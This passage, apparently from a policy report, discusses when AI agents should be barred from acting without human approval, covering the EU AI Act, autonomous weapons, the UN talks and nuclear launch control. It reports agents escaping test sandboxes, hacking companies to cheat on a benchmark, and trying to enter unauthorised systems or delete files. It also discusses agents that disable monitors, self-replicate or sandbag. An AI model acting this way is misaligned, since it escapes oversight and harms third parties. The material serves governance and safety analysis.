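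### Putting the limits where the agent cannot change them

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think fears of uncontrollable agents rely on unrealistic assumptions, because people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. Such caps, like all the tiers above, depend on agents staying within their permissions, but agents may not do so. Reuters gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

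Less capable agents can also try to exceed their permissions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents. In the tests, people could manipulate the agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

Where a limit is enforced therefore matters as much as its size. If the shop only instructs its agent to ask before paying €50 or more, the agent may fail to follow the instruction or may follow a contrary one hidden in a complaint. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through the system around the agent where possible. For example, the payment system could reject any refund of €50 or more that lacks an employee's authorisation, regardless of the agent's output. Before launch, the shop should try to make the agent break each rule and confirm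 that the system stops it.

The shop could go further and give the agent its own refund account, with €500 in it and no overdraft. An employee would top up the account each morning after checking the previous day's refunds. As long as the agent had no access to any other account, it could lose no more than that €500, even if it ignored every instruction and the approval software failed.

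## Arguments for prohibiting unsupervised action outright

The online shop can leave its agent alone with €500 because it can afford to lose that much, but no loss is acceptable when an agent might launch a missile or send an innocent person to prison. For actions like these, some philosophers, scientists and lawmakers want an outright ban on unsupervised action, so that a person has to decide every time, however well the system has performed. This is stricter than an approval tier, which an organisation can relax when the results are good. Utah's acne pilot, for example, can drop advance approval after the first 100 patients.

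### Three rules that people call bans

The word "ban" covers three rules, which differ in whether a human decision makes the act lawful.

| Rule | Example | Is it lawful if a person decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an act | Forging a signature | No, and it is just as unlawful without AI |
| Prohibited practice | Using AI to read employees' emotions from their faces | No, although a manager may still guess how an employee feels |
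| Ban on unsupervised action | Finding that a benefits claimant in Michigan committed fraud | Yes |

A ban on unsupervised action is the hardest of these to justify, because the lawmaker has no objection to the act itself. Michigan still wants to find and penalise fraud. Defenders of such a ban therefore have to show what a human decision adds that better software would not. If a 400% penalty is unjust, the state should abolish it, because an official's signature doesn't make it just. If the software makes too many mistakes, the state could fix it or stop using it.

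Campaigners often mix bans on unsupervised AI action with bans that apply regardless of supervision. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its examples include delegating nuclear launch authority to AI, although people could still order a launch themselves. They also include social scoring, which would be banned no matter who supervised it, and generating child sexual abuse material, which is a crime with or without AI.

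A ban on unsupervised action is harder to enforce than a ban on a product. An inspector can establish that a company sells emotion recognition software by looking at the product. With unsupervised action, she has to find out whether the person who signed actually made the decision, and she can't determine that from the signature alone.

### What the AI Act prohibits even under supervision

Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains prohibited practices. Eight have applied since February 2025:

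- harmful manipulation through deceptive or subliminal techniques;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring;
- predicting from a profile alone that somebody will commit a crime;
- scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- emotion recognition at work and in schools;
- inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data;
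- live facial recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions.

Most of these practices do their harm when they work as intended, so supervision does not make them acceptable. An employer whose software reads employees' faces accurately invades their privacy more than one whose software guesses, so a reviewer who corrected the errors would only make the surveillance more effective.

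Some of the rules in Article 5 depend on human judgement. The ban on predicting crime doesn't cover software that supports a person's assessment of a suspect, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Article 5 also contains a narrow ban on unsupervised action. Where police may use live facial recognition, they may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based on the match alone.

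Two more prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

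The European Parliament and Council set different tests for providers and for the organisations and people who use a system. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards, such as filters or refusal training. A user breaks it only by trying to produce the material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator to make pictures of sofas therefore doesn't break the rule, though the generator's provider may.

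Human approval would not make a "nudification" app lawful, even if a moderator checked every image, because only the person in the picture can consent. The ban does not cover, for example, cartoonish depictions or medical images of a patient who cannot consent in an emergency. Companies do not yet have final guidance on these limits. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

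Parliament and the Council acknowledged that the new bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but defended them as narrow and proportionate. If the same conduct is also a crime under national law, member states must not punish somebody twice for it. Apart from the rule on facial recognition matches, Article 5 covers few lawful acts that a machine should not decide on alone. Five arguments address such acts.

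### Harm that nobody can correct

One argument for an outright ban concerns actions whose harm nobody can undo or make up for. Most safety rules assume that people learn from mistakes. If a faulty payroll feed wrongly suspends benefits, for example, claimants complain, and the office repays them and repairs the feed. When the harm is irreversible, however, a mistake has to be caught before the action. Since any system that acts often enough will eventually make a mistake, the argument concludes that a person should review every such action first.

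The weak point of these arguments is the assumption that waiting for approval is safe. Some public defibrillators give a shock without anybody pressing a button. When a heart stops pumping, the patient's chance of survival falls by about a tenth with every minute's delay. A wrong shock could be fatal, but the patient could also die while someone willing to approve a correct shock is being found.

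We can compare the two harms. Let *e* be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that a reviewer stops, *H* the harm from a wrong action, and *D* the harm from delaying a correct one. If the reviewer never blocks a correct action, review helps only if

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *D*

Suppose that 1% of actions are wrong, each wrong action kills one person, and a human reviewer stops 40% of the wrong actions. Review then prevents 0.004 deaths per action. If waiting for review raises the risk of death by more than about 0.4 percentage points each time the action is correct, review causes more deaths than it prevents. Delaying a defibrillator shock raises the risk by far more than that, whereas delaying a demolition raises it by far less, because an empty building can stand for another day while an engineer checks the address.

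The argument for prohibition holds for irreversible actions that can be delayed, and a lawmaker who relies on it should consider the delay from human review as carefully as the harm from the action. Weapons are a disputed case because an attack may leave only minutes to respond.

Even where the argument holds, it depends on how often the system errs and how many of its errors reviewers stop, and both can change. If reviewers stop none of the wrong actions, the ban only causes delay. If the system becomes much more accurate, they have fewer errors to stop. The case for keeping a person in charge lasts much longer when nobody can test how the system would handle a disaster. A manufacturer can test a defibrillator on thousands of recorded heartbeats, but nobody has thousands of recorded nuclear crises with the right answer to each, so the error rate stays unknown no matter how good the technology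 gets.

### Judgement that a machine may lack

A claimant misses the deadline for renewing her housing support because she is in hospital. The rule requires her payment to stop. A sensible official reads her letter and makes an exception, although no written exception covers hospital stays.

A second argument is that AI systems should not make decisions like this alone because they require judgement, meaning the ability to notice when a case is unusual and to weigh reasons that no rule lists. If AI systems lack that ability, they will treat unusual people as if they were ordinary, and the people with the most complicated lives will suffer most.

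The argument that machines can't handle exceptions was more convincing when the machine was a program that compared dates. A language model can read a hospital letter and recommend an exception, and it may do so more consistently than a tired official. If a ban rests on this argument, it should be relaxed as models get better at handling exceptions.

Supporters of prohibition also tend to compare the machine with an ideal official, but the fair comparison is with the people who would actually make the decision, in the time they would have. When Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed fraud findings from cases that had gone to a human investigator, it reversed 44% of them.

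Average error rates are not enough for that comparison. Suppose officials get 6% of cases wrong, and their errors are scattered because each official has different blind spots. An agent gets only 3% wrong, but nearly all of its errors concern claimants with irregular work. If those claimants are a tenth of the total, the agent is wrong in almost 30% of their cases. An office would then have good reason to keep people in charge of that group, but much less reason to keep them in charge of everyone else.

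Some philosophers make the stronger claim that real judgement requires caring about what happens to the person, and that no amount of accuracy can replace this care. But this is a claim about what people are owed, not about mistakes, so it is only as strong as the argument from dignity.

### Decisions for which nobody is responsible

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of the things learning machines do. On his account, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted.

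Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers are poor candidates if they warned that the weapon might choose the wrong target. Blaming the commander is unfair if the weapon chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

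One reply is that the law can set in advance who must pay for harm, as it does for the owners of dangerous animals, without first settling the philosophical question of who is to blame. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a Harvard proposal that borrows from medieval English rules on tame and wild animals and would make whoever actually controls an AI agent liable for it.

UK regulators have taken the same general approach. On 30 October 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, published a joint statement on personal AI agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents. The CMA (2026), the member responsible for competition and consumer protection, repeated the point when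 Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK that November, saying that the consumer protection rules for agents are the same as for any other product or service. A firm that uses an agent to sell washing machines would therefore be responsible for a misleading claim about a machine, whether the agent or a member of staff wrote it.

It can be difficult to work out which firm is responsible for an agent's actions. One company may supply the language model, another the software that directs it, and others the tools and data. SCL's *When AI Acts* explains that this makes it much harder to settle who is legally responsible for personal data. An agent that works across several platforms can also come under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, on a DRCF paper from March 2026, reports that this exposes gaps in regulation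 designed for separate sectors.

Liability can also fall on the wrong party. In a September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to organisations that deploy their systems, even though these organisations are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. It also warned that gaps between regulators will leave some people without redress. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. The government's reply was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

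These are serious problems, but lawmakers can solve them with better liability rules instead of a ban. For a claimant who lost her rent money, a rule that makes the office repay her quickly helps more than knowing which official to blame.

Sparrow's argument survives this reply only where a machine has killed someone on purpose. Liability determines who pays, but Sparrow is concerned with who deserves blame, which an insurance payment doesn't settle. We accept that nobody may be to blame when a lift fails, because nobody meant it to hurt anyone, but this is much harder to accept when the killing was deliberate.

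Even with a ban on unsupervised action, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An official who has 84 seconds for each file is in that position. If lawmakers want the ban to close the responsibility gap, they must guarantee the official the time, information and authority to decide. Otherwise it would be fairer to blame the manager who chose the system and accepted its error rate.

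### Whether people are owed a human decision

Suppose human judges wrongly jail 8 of every 100 innocent defendants, and a machine would wrongly jail only 3. Someone who still wants human judges can't appeal to accuracy, but might appeal to dignity. On this view, when the state takes away a defendant's freedom, it owes the defendant the attention of a person who can understand what a year in prison is like and has to face the fact of imposing it. A machine can't give the defendant that attention, even when its decision is correct.

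Dignity already matters in EU law, and Parliament and the Council cited it as one reason for banning nudification systems. But that ban covers something degrading, so it doesn't establish that an ordinary, lawful decision becomes degrading because a machine made it.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined that step in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq considered four possible grounds for such a right: human decisions might be more accurate, let those affected take part and hear reasons, treat each case individually, or avoid harms that machine decisions cause to others. In Huq's view, none of these supports a general right to a human decision. A machine can be more accurate than a person, and many human officials give no real reasons and sort people into groups. Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

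This is a strong answer to the view that human decisions are usually personal, because the official with 84 seconds per file never learns the claimant's story. An agent that asked the claimant what had happened, waited for an answer and explained its conclusion might show her more respect in practice, regardless of how much it understands.

The argument from dignity is even harder to defend in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is identified, and it does not shoot out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. If Arkin is right, requiring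 humans to make these decisions could lead to more civilian deaths, and it is strange to impose that on civilians for the sake of their dignity.

However, Arkin's claim is about what robots could do if engineers succeeded, so it doesn't justify using a weapon that can't yet tell a civilian from a combatant. Someone who believes in the dignity argument can also accept that robots would produce better results and still object, because she thinks the wrong lies in how the person dies. Experiments can't settle that disagreement, because it is about whether those making the decision owe people anything beyond a good result.

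For most decisions, an alternative to a ban is to let the affected person choose between a human and a machine. A defendant who trusts the machine's lower error rate could choose it over a human judge. Respect for people seems to favour this over a ban, which would force a human decision even on those who don't want one. The choice must be real, so the state could not make people wait two years for a human decision. Nobody can offer the target of a weapon this choice, which is one reason the argument for an outright ban is stronger for autonomous weapons.

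### Actions that would remove human control

All the safeguards in the benefits office depend on people being able to see what the agent does, limit it and switch it off. Suppose the agent could edit the setting that says which suspensions need approval. It would then have no effective limits at all, even if it had never changed the setting. The last argument generalises from this:

1. People will give AI systems some permissions that turn out to be mistakes.
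2. They can correct those mistakes only while they can still monitor, restrict and stop the systems.
3. Some actions take away that ability, such as switching off a monitor or copying a system to computers its operator doesn't control.
4. So no system should take such an action unless people have decided on it.

An agent that disables its own monitoring may do no damage that day and still make every later mistake harder to fix. This concern is different from irreversible harm. If an agent deletes a database, the data is lost, but people can still stop the agent from deleting the next one.

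Prohibiting certain unsupervised actions has wide support among scientists. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is a ban on unsupervised action, since approval makes the act permissible. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise lists "unauthorized self-replication" among behaviours AI systems must not engage in.

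The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, many had also signed a 2024 statement against autonomous replication, power-seeking, cyberattacks and sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test). As of early December, governments do not appear to have agreed on the red lines the Global Call requested.

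An agent can break out of its limits simply because they are in the way of an ordinary task. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face just to cheat on a benchmark, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also hacked companies, after being given internet access by mistake during tests.

The hardest part is defining exactly which actions the ban covers. Many companies let an agent start several copies of itself to share a large job, and cloud software routinely adds copies when demand rises. A coding agent that fixes a bug in its own logging tool has changed its oversight, probably for the better. "Power-seeking" is vaguer still, since an agent that requests a bigger budget is seeking power of a kind. A broad definition would stop a great deal of harmless work, while a narrow one would be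 easy to get around. The Global Call postpones the problem by endorsing no specific red lines and leaving the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, which probably helped it attract signatures.

A workable rule could use boundaries the operator has already set. An agent may start copies of itself on the computers assigned to it, but not on any others. It may propose a change to its logs, permissions, spending limits or off-switch, but a person has to make the change. Under this rule, the cloud copies are allowed, and an engineer has to make the bug fix, which will usually take a few minutes.

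A company can check compliance with such a rule fairly well, because it can withhold the passwords the agent would need and test whether the agent can get them anyway. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a tool that monitors a model's actions and automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape. People don't approve each step, but they stay in control as long as the model can't alter the tool.

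Compliance is much harder to check between countries. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model is a file that can be copied, and a government could train or run one in a data centre that no inspector knows about. If models also hide their abilities in tests, even a cooperative government might not know what its systems can do. These problems make a treaty difficult, but they are a poor reason for a company or government not to apply the rule to its own systems.

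### How long each ban should last

A permanent ban needs a reason that would still hold if the technology improved. Some of the five arguments provide one, while others only support leaving decisions to people for now.

| Argument | What would end the case for a ban | How long a ban can last |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Reviewers prevent less harm than the delay causes | Until the evidence changes, or indefinitely if nobody can test the system realistically |
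| Judgement | The system does better than real officials, including in unusual cases | Until the evidence changes |
| Responsibility | The law makes a suitable party answer for the harm | Until the law improves, except perhaps for deliberate killing |
| Dignity | No improvement in performance would | Permanently, for those who accept it |
| Human control | People can verify that a system is safe without the power to stop it | Indefinitely, and only people may lift it |

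Human control gives the best grounds for a lasting ban on systems changing their own oversight without approval. A system might become so reliable that people rightly decide to give it more freedom, but that has to be their decision. If it could change its own oversight, it could act on its own assessment of its reliability, regardless of how much its developers trusted it. Companies don't let even an excellent accountant audit her own books. Few useful tasks require an agent to change its own limits without asking, so the ban would also do little to reduce its usefulness.

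The argument from dignity could also support a permanent ban, but only for people who share its premise, and many thoughtful people don't. Resting a wide ban on it alone would be unwise. It is most persuasive for a few grave acts, such as killing, where the person affected has no say and the irreversible harm is also a reason for a ban.

The other bans should come with a review date. The AI Act already requires the Commission to keep Article 5 under review, and that process has so far made the list of prohibited practices longer. A review should also be able to shorten it. Ending a ban automatically after five years would be riskier, because a busy parliament might let it lapse without looking at the evidence. The ban should continue until those who want to use the system make the case, with evidence, for lifting it.

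The benefits office could keep testing its agent without breaking the ban, by comparing the agent's recommendations with the decisions of officials who haven't seen them and looking separately at unusual claimants. If the agent made better decisions than officials for those claimants too, the argument from judgement would no longer justify keeping officials in charge of benefits decisions.

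## Weapons and nuclear launch

The arguments for banning unsupervised action are strongest for deliberate killing and nuclear war. The United States and China have publicly agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments have discussed autonomy in other weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. One difficulty is that armed forces have long used some weapons that select their own targets, and even the Red Cross, a leading advocate of new rules, would keep many of them legal.

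### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after a person activates it. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, both use versions of this definition.

An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the weapon's sensors detect something like heat, shape or movement, and it strikes whatever matches a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activated it cannot know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The test in ICRC (2021) is whether a person chooses the specific target.

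An ordinary landmine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, though it seems odd to say that a mine selects anything, because the soldier who buries it can't know which person or vehicle will set it off, perhaps years later. A mine that a soldier detonates by remote control, after seeing who is beside it, is not autonomous.

A warship's last defence against missiles is often a gun that detects, tracks and shoots at them by itself. The gun is autonomous even if a sailor is "on the loop", meaning that she watches it and can stop it. She has little time to step in, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last six kilometres in 20 seconds. The gun is still much less dangerous to civilians than a mine, because it targets missiles rather than people and fires only while the crew has it switched on.

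A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area before it dives into a target and explodes. It is autonomous if its operator launches it programmed to hit any radar of a certain type, but not if the operator watches its video and picks out a radar, even if it steers itself. One aircraft may have both modes. The ICRC warned in 2021 that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could make many remote-controlled weapons autonomous. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore be hard to verify, since an inspector can't tell from examining the aircraft which mode its owner will use in a war.

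The line is also unclear when an operator chooses a group of targets. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a target that the operator selected, so a munition that picks one tank from the formation is only semi-autonomous, while one that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous. The distinction is reasonable while the formation stays together in open country, but less so if the tanks have driven into a town by the time the munition arrives.

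*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating a whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The ICRC's definition excludes software that only advises people. The CSIS approach would cover a case that the ICRC's might miss, in which a program picks a target and a gun crew fires at the coordinates without checking them. No person has really chosen the target in that case, even though the gun is not autonomous.

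### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its rules for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where to activate a weapon, against what and for how long.

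The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the phrase. According to an annotated copy of the directive from the think tank CNAS (2023), the phrase has been central to the US position at the UN, and changing it would have been very significant. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's gun has to fire faster than anyone could approve each shot. But a standard that can fit any amount of supervision does not by itself rule out any weapon.

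Senior review gives the directive its practical force. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the weapon has had a legal review and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

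Many weapons never need it. The table applies the 2023 text to the cases above and adds one that hunts people.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Whatever sets it off | No, because the directive excludes mines |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | The gun, while a sailor can stop it | No, because supervised defence of a crewed ship is exempt |
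| Loitering munition sent to hit one radar | The operator | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Loitering munition sent to look for radars | The munition | Yes |
| Loitering munition sent to look for enemy soldiers | The munition | Yes |

The other exemptions cover the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people. The directive therefore uses some of the same criteria as other tiering schemes, including severity and supervision. It bans nothing outright, since the officials can approve even the munition in the last row.

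Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The directive binds only the Defense Department. Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, with the stated aim of keeping pace with AI. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions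 over replacing them.

The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. A defence bill would make some of it law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill refers to human judgement without explaining what that involves. It would also make the department report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The reporting duty is probably the more useful part, since Congress could then see whether the reviews work.

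The Pentagon is preparing to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts all others. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

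The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, and the ICRC argues that this rule covers unpredictable weapons. It thinks weapons that use machine learning would probably count as unpredictable, especially if they keep learning after activation.

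The ICRC's wording may be too broad. If engineers freeze a recognition program before launch and test it on many thousands of images, they may be able to predict how often it will fail without being able to explain each failure. On a strict reading, the wording would still ban the weapon. A treaty should specify how much test evidence is enough, or states will disagree about nearly every modern system.

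The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A person's status can therefore change within seconds, in ways that a stored profile of shapes and movements can't capture. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds, with an argument close to the one from dignity. The ban would restrict only unsupervised action, since a soldier could still attack the same person with a remote-controlled weapon.

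Under the proposal, the remaining autonomous weapons would have to meet several conditions:

- they attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships;
- they operate for a limited time, in a limited area, and make a limited number of strikes;
- they operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- a person can supervise them and switch them off in time or, where that isn't feasible, they destroy or disable themselves.

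These conditions follow from the ICRC's view of when an attack begins. Because nobody intervenes after activation, the commander has to judge at that moment whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. She can make that judgment if the weapon will be active for an hour over empty sea, but not if it will be active for a week over a city.

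Even if a munition's software rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, a large share of the targets it identifies can be civilian when many civilian vehicles are present. Suppose a munition looks for tanks in an area with two tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles. Its software recognises every tank and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. On average, it will identify four targets, two of them civilian. In an area without civilian vehicles, the same software would make no such mistakes.

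Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons react faster, let a few people direct many weapons, and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator. Some add that they could be more precise, or follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. The ICRC replies that the right comparison is between people who choose the targets of their weapons and people who don't. It expects the second group to do worse because they know less about what they will hit.

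The comparison is right, but its result depends on the case. If jamming makes a remote-controlled drone useless, a commander might shell an enemy radar instead, which could kill more people nearby than an autonomous munition would. Tests could show which is worse. Attacks on people are different, because better aim doesn't help a weapon recognise that somebody is trying to surrender. ICRC's argument about those attacks is stronger than its prediction about precision.

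The ICRC's proposal also has precedents. States restricted landmines in 1980 and 1996, and most of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. In 1995, they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The ICRC thinks early bans like this work best because nobody has to give up a weapon that is already in service. In 2021, it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except mines, and almost all other autonomous weapons had a human supervisor. But it now warns that armed forces are loosening these limits.

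### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A formal group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Most states want binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2023, 164 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution that called for action, according to the ICRC. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC president called for immediate negotiations and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). They saw the CCW's Review Conference that November as the clearest path to a treaty (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

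Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the conference in Geneva. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the main disagreement. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Russia contended that these laws already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.

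Russia has a point, since the ICRC itself believes existing law forbids some of these weapons, but states disagree about which ones. A government that thinks it may lawfully send a munition to hunt for soldiers will not stop because another government reads the same rules differently. A treaty could settle which weapons are forbidden, while voluntary norms would leave each state to its own interpretation.

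The final negotiations ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how the text changed. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the draft called for negotiations on "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" instead of a protocol. Russia reportedly still objected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer included the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

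The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will then decide whether it is binding. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. ICRC's assessment is more convincing, because the same states can use the same consensus rule to block a binding text in 2028.

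Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could instead negotiate it outside the CCW, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. Some military powers never joined the mine ban, yet the ICRC credits it with a vast fall in the number of victims. An autonomous weapons treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the countries most able to build such weapons. It could still stop its members from buying, making or using them, and the CCW group's draft might serve as a starting text.

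### Human control over nuclear launch

States have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

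One reason for the agreement is that nuclear states usually gain little from automatic launch. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its capital, so it can wait for a person to decide. The harm from a mistaken launch, however, has no reliable upper limit.

In 2019, however, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response system. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. It could pass on an order to retaliate if the country's leaders were dead, although by most accounts a small crew still had to take the final step. The worry about time is legitimate, but better protection for leaders and communications would address it without the risk that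 a software error starts a war.

The defence act for 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A stronger bill from 2023 would have denied funding to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

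These texts bind governments only loosely. The 2022 and 2024 statements are political promises without inspections, and the US-Chinese statement doesn't specify what human control requires. The American act is law, but it states a policy without setting a penalty, and a later Congress could repeal it. The texts are useful mainly as a public standard, because a government that built an automatic launch system would be violating a public commitment, but they don't guarantee compliance.

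The texts also allow AI in early warning, where it could analyse satellite images, estimate whether an attack is under way and suggest a response. A president could then base the final decision on a machine's mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence assessment, he would have had less reason to doubt it.

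Even an excellent warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose it raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. There would then be about 100 false alarms for every real attack. An official who trusted an alarm because the system was nearly always right on ordinary days would probably be mistaken.

The 2022 wording deals with this better than the US-Chinese statement because it covers actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. But it doesn't specify what the people involved must be able to see. A stronger commitment would require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor and let officers examine the data from each before software combined them.

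### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

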